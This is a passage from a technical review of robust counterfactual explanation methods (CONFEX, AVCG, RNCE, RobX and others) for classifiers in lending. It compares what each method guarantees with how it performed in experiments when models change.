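The search is a *mixed-integer linear program*, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so one yes-or-no variable per unit is enough to describe a ReLU network exactly. A solver can then prove that no closer point meets the requirements, whereas a gradient search may stop early or find nothing.

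CONFEX-LCP needs extra variables for every held-out example, which makes it too slow for large datasets. CONFEX-Tree does most of the work beforehand. It splits the held-out examples into boxes until no feature varies by more than $h$ within a box, and stores one cut-off for each box. A candidate must also lie within $h/2$ of the middle of its box in every feature. For each box $g$, the guarantee is

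$$P\bigl(y\in C(x)\mid x\in g\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

where $C(x)$ is the predicted set, $y$ the true outcome and $\alpha$ the permitted error rate.

The coverage guarantee applies to a random new person in the box, but the search still picks a particular point. The guarantee also counts all the prediction sets in the box together, including those with two labels, which always contain the true label in a two-class problem. Suppose the model gives 80 of the 100 people in a box both labels and the other 20 only "repays", and half of those 20 default. Coverage is exactly 90%, but half of the single-label predictions, the only ones CONFEX accepts, are wrong.

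### What the CONFEX experiments found

Bilkhoo and colleagues tested for this by replacing the constructed counterfactual with the nearest real test case whose set contained only the target class. The true class of a real case is known, so they could count how often it matched the target. The table gives their results for a small neural network on Californian house prices at the 90% level. Bandwidths are multiples of the median distance between data points. Plausibility runs from −1 to +1, and higher is better.

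| Search | Bandwidth | Distance from query | Plausibility | Share truly in target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest valid point | none | 0.02 | 0.38 | not tested |
| CONFEX-Naive | none | 0.03 | 0.36 | 71% |
| CONFEX-Tree | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 73% |
| CONFEX-Tree | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 69% |
| CONFEX-Tree | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 84% |
| CONFEX-Tree | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 94% |
| CONFEX-Tree | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 100% |

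The guarantee for boxes applies at every bandwidth, but the selected cases reached 90% only at the two smallest. The counterfactuals at those two bandwidths were six and ten times as far from the query as the nearest valid point. On the German Credit data, a bandwidth of 0.2 gave 97.5%, while 0.3 gave 38.5%, worse than the 56% for CONFEX-Naive. A bank that used CONFEX-Tree would have to run this test on its own data before trusting the 90%.

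A stricter level can also produce worse counterfactuals. With a bandwidth of 0.05 and a level of 99%, the house-price counterfactuals were 1.39 away from the query and had a plausibility of −1.00, the worst possible. Bilkhoo and colleagues suspect the method had settled on outliers.

At the best bandwidth, CONFEX-Tree scored 0.72 for plausibility, compared with 0.47 for Wachter and colleagues' search and −0.61 for ECCCo. Schut and colleagues' search scored −0.98, but Bilkhoo and colleagues ran it on a single network, without the ensemble it relies on. They also chose CONFEX-Tree's bandwidth based on plausibility, which somewhat favours their method.

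*Sensitivity*, one of two robustness measures, is how far the counterfactual moves when the query changes slightly, relative to the distance between query and counterfactual. CONFEX-Tree scored 0.026, about the same as ECCCo, while the nearest valid point scored 4.18. Two applicants with almost identical forms should therefore get similar advice from CONFEX-Tree.

The other test adds noise to the counterfactual and uses an adapted form of Dutta and colleagues' stability score. CONFEX-Tree scored only 0.10, compared with 0.32 for ECCCo and 0.46 for Schut and colleagues' search. But the noise typically moved a point by about 0.3, according to the published formula, which is more than the whole change CONFEX-Tree recommended. The test favours methods that go far past the boundary, and it is weak evidence about what happens to an applicant who narrowly misses her goal.

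Bilkhoo and colleagues did not test counterfactuals on retrained models, and the guarantee does not cover retraining. If the bank replaces its model, it has to compute new cut-offs, and the old counterfactual may not meet them.

### AVCG trains against many models at once

Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin (2026), in *AVCG*, address model changes directly. AVCG (Amortized Variational Counterfactual Generator) is a network that learns to write counterfactuals for a whole distribution of models. Like GLAM-CLUE, it replaces the search for each query with a learned step. For each training example, it minimises

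$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[\ln P_\theta\bigl(y'\mid g(x,y',z)\bigr)\bigr]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid y',x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\bigr)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[d\bigl(g(x,y',z),x\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $g$ is the generator, $\theta$ are the weights of a model drawn from the distribution, and $z$ is a random code that allows several counterfactuals for the same query. The first term rewards a high target probability across the models. The second keeps the codes close to a simple distribution $p(z)$, and the third keeps the counterfactual close to the query.

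Because of the logarithm, the first term penalises disagreement between models. If nine models give the target 99% and one gives it 1%, the average probability is 89.2% and the term is 0.47. If all ten give it 89.2%, the average is the same but the term is only 0.11.

Duell and colleagues obtain their models by switching off random units in one trained network. The Bayesian version draws a new selection of units each time. The other version keeps a fixed list of models, called a *Rashomon set*, whose validation loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the lowest. Their widest setting, $\epsilon=0.8$, hardly restricts the set if the loss is cross-entropy, because even a two-class model that always gives each class a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

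Their guarantee applies to a new model drawn from the same distribution. If the average target probability is $\mu$ and the variance is $\sigma^2$, then

$$P\bigl(\text{new model's probability}>\mu-\beta\bigr)\ge 1-\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}$$

The variance measured on the Adult data was about 0.002. With that variance, an assumed average of 95% and $\beta=0.45$, at least 99% of such models would still give the target more than 50%. A simpler bound in the same paper uses only the average and guarantees 90%.

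The weak point is the assumption that the new model is a copy of the old one with some units switched off. This isn't true of a network that the bank trains from scratch, so Duell and colleagues also trained five separate networks on the same kind of data and counted how many accepted each counterfactual. The table gives the average shares.

| Data | Schut and colleagues | AVCG, Bayesian | AVCG, $\epsilon=0$ | AVCG, $\epsilon=0.8$ |
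|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Breast cancer | 66% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Heart disease | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spambase | 77% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST | 25% | 89% | 48% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12% | 77% | 32% | 51% |

The most informative comparison is with $\epsilon=0$, which admits only the models with the lowest loss. On the image data, the reported spreads are consistent with a set containing just one model. Training against many models clearly made the counterfactuals more robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the tabular data, $\epsilon=0$ already reached 100%, so the variety of models cannot explain the robustness there.

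The tabular results may look good because the generator gives everyone nearly the same safe profile. On Adult, the counterfactuals did not change measurably when the query changed slightly, and their average distance from real members of the target class varied by only about 0.05, compared with about 3 for Schut and colleagues' search. Duell and colleagues' tables omit the distance between query and counterfactual, which would show whether this is happening.

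AVCG takes about a thousandth of a second per counterfactual, while the search by Schut and colleagues takes 0.04 seconds on Adult and 1.8 seconds on CIFAR-10. But the bank has to train the generator first, and train it again for a new model.

### Ambiguous queries

Uncertainty about the query might also predict how reliable its counterfactual will be. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten tabular datasets in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*. Their counterfactual is the nearest training example whose label differs from the model's prediction for the query. They recommend showing people a counterfactual if the query has high aleatoric uncertainty, and withholding explanations if it has high epistemic uncertainty.

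The correlation between a query's aleatoric uncertainty and its distance from this counterfactual depended on how uncertainty was measured. With a measure based on the query's nearest neighbours, it ran from −0.45 to −0.89, so more ambiguous queries tended to have closer counterfactuals. With the entropy formula for ensembles, it ran from −0.69 to +0.30. The neighbour-based correlations are strong partly because of how the measure is defined, since a query with close neighbours of another class gets both a high uncertainty and a short distance.

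Zhu and colleagues describe these counterfactuals as stable, but they measured only closeness. They did not add noise to the counterfactuals or retrain the model. Where classes overlap, the current model may not even assign the counterfactual to the desired class, because the method checks the training example's label, not the model's prediction for it. An applicant with a 45% probability of approval is close to the decision boundary, but if she stops just past it, a small change in the model can turn her approval back into a rejection.

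### Testing guarantees on eight kinds of model change

Other methods give guarantees about changes to a network's weights. The table sets out the scope of each guarantee.

| Method | Changes or cases covered | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| RNCE | Every change that keeps each weight within a fixed small interval, with the same architecture | The counterfactual stays valid, with certainty |
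| APΔS | Random weight changes up to a fixed size, with the same architecture | It stays valid for a chosen share of changes, at a chosen level of statistical confidence |
| BetaRCE | Models drawn from a distribution that the user defines | A lower bound on the probability that it stays valid |
| PSCE | A data update with a known divergence | A minimum for the new average probability |
| CONFEX-Tree | New people in the same box, with the model unchanged | The predicted set contains the true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$ |
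| AVCG | Models drawn from the distribution used in training | A minimum probability that a new model's output exceeds a chosen level |

Kostrzewa and Zięba tested the first three, along with RobX, two other robust methods and two ordinary ones, on four tabular datasets. They made 200 changed versions of each of five networks per dataset. Some versions had slightly altered weights, and others came from retraining with a new random start, resampled, added or deleted data, flipped labels, different training settings or a different architecture. They tested every method on the same changed models.

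Small weight changes altered 0.95% of the networks' predictions, while retraining on resampled data altered 4.9%. On the breast cancer data, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals stayed valid after small weight changes, but 11% did after retraining from a new random start. APΔS's guarantee does not cover retraining. Wachter and colleagues' search, which has no guarantee, kept at least 50% of its counterfactuals valid under every kind of change on the same data.

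Kostrzewa and Zięba found RobX the most dependable, with at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals staying valid on every dataset and under every kind of change. RNCE never fell below 95%, though its certificate does not cover retraining either. More robust counterfactuals were generally farther from the query, with APΔS always the closest and the stricter version of RobX always the farthest. On HELOC, however, a stricter stability threshold raised RobX's average distance from 0.96 to 1.37 without making it noticeably more robust. Retrieving the nearest suitable training example gave counterfactuals about as far from the query as those of the robust methods, but on three datasets they were 12 to 18 percentage points less robust.

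None of these tests changed the bank's lending policy or the economy. To let the applicant rely on its advice, the bank can promise to approve her if she meets the stated conditions by a certain date. That promise would hold however the model changed, and the bank would bear the risk that a new model would correctly reject her.
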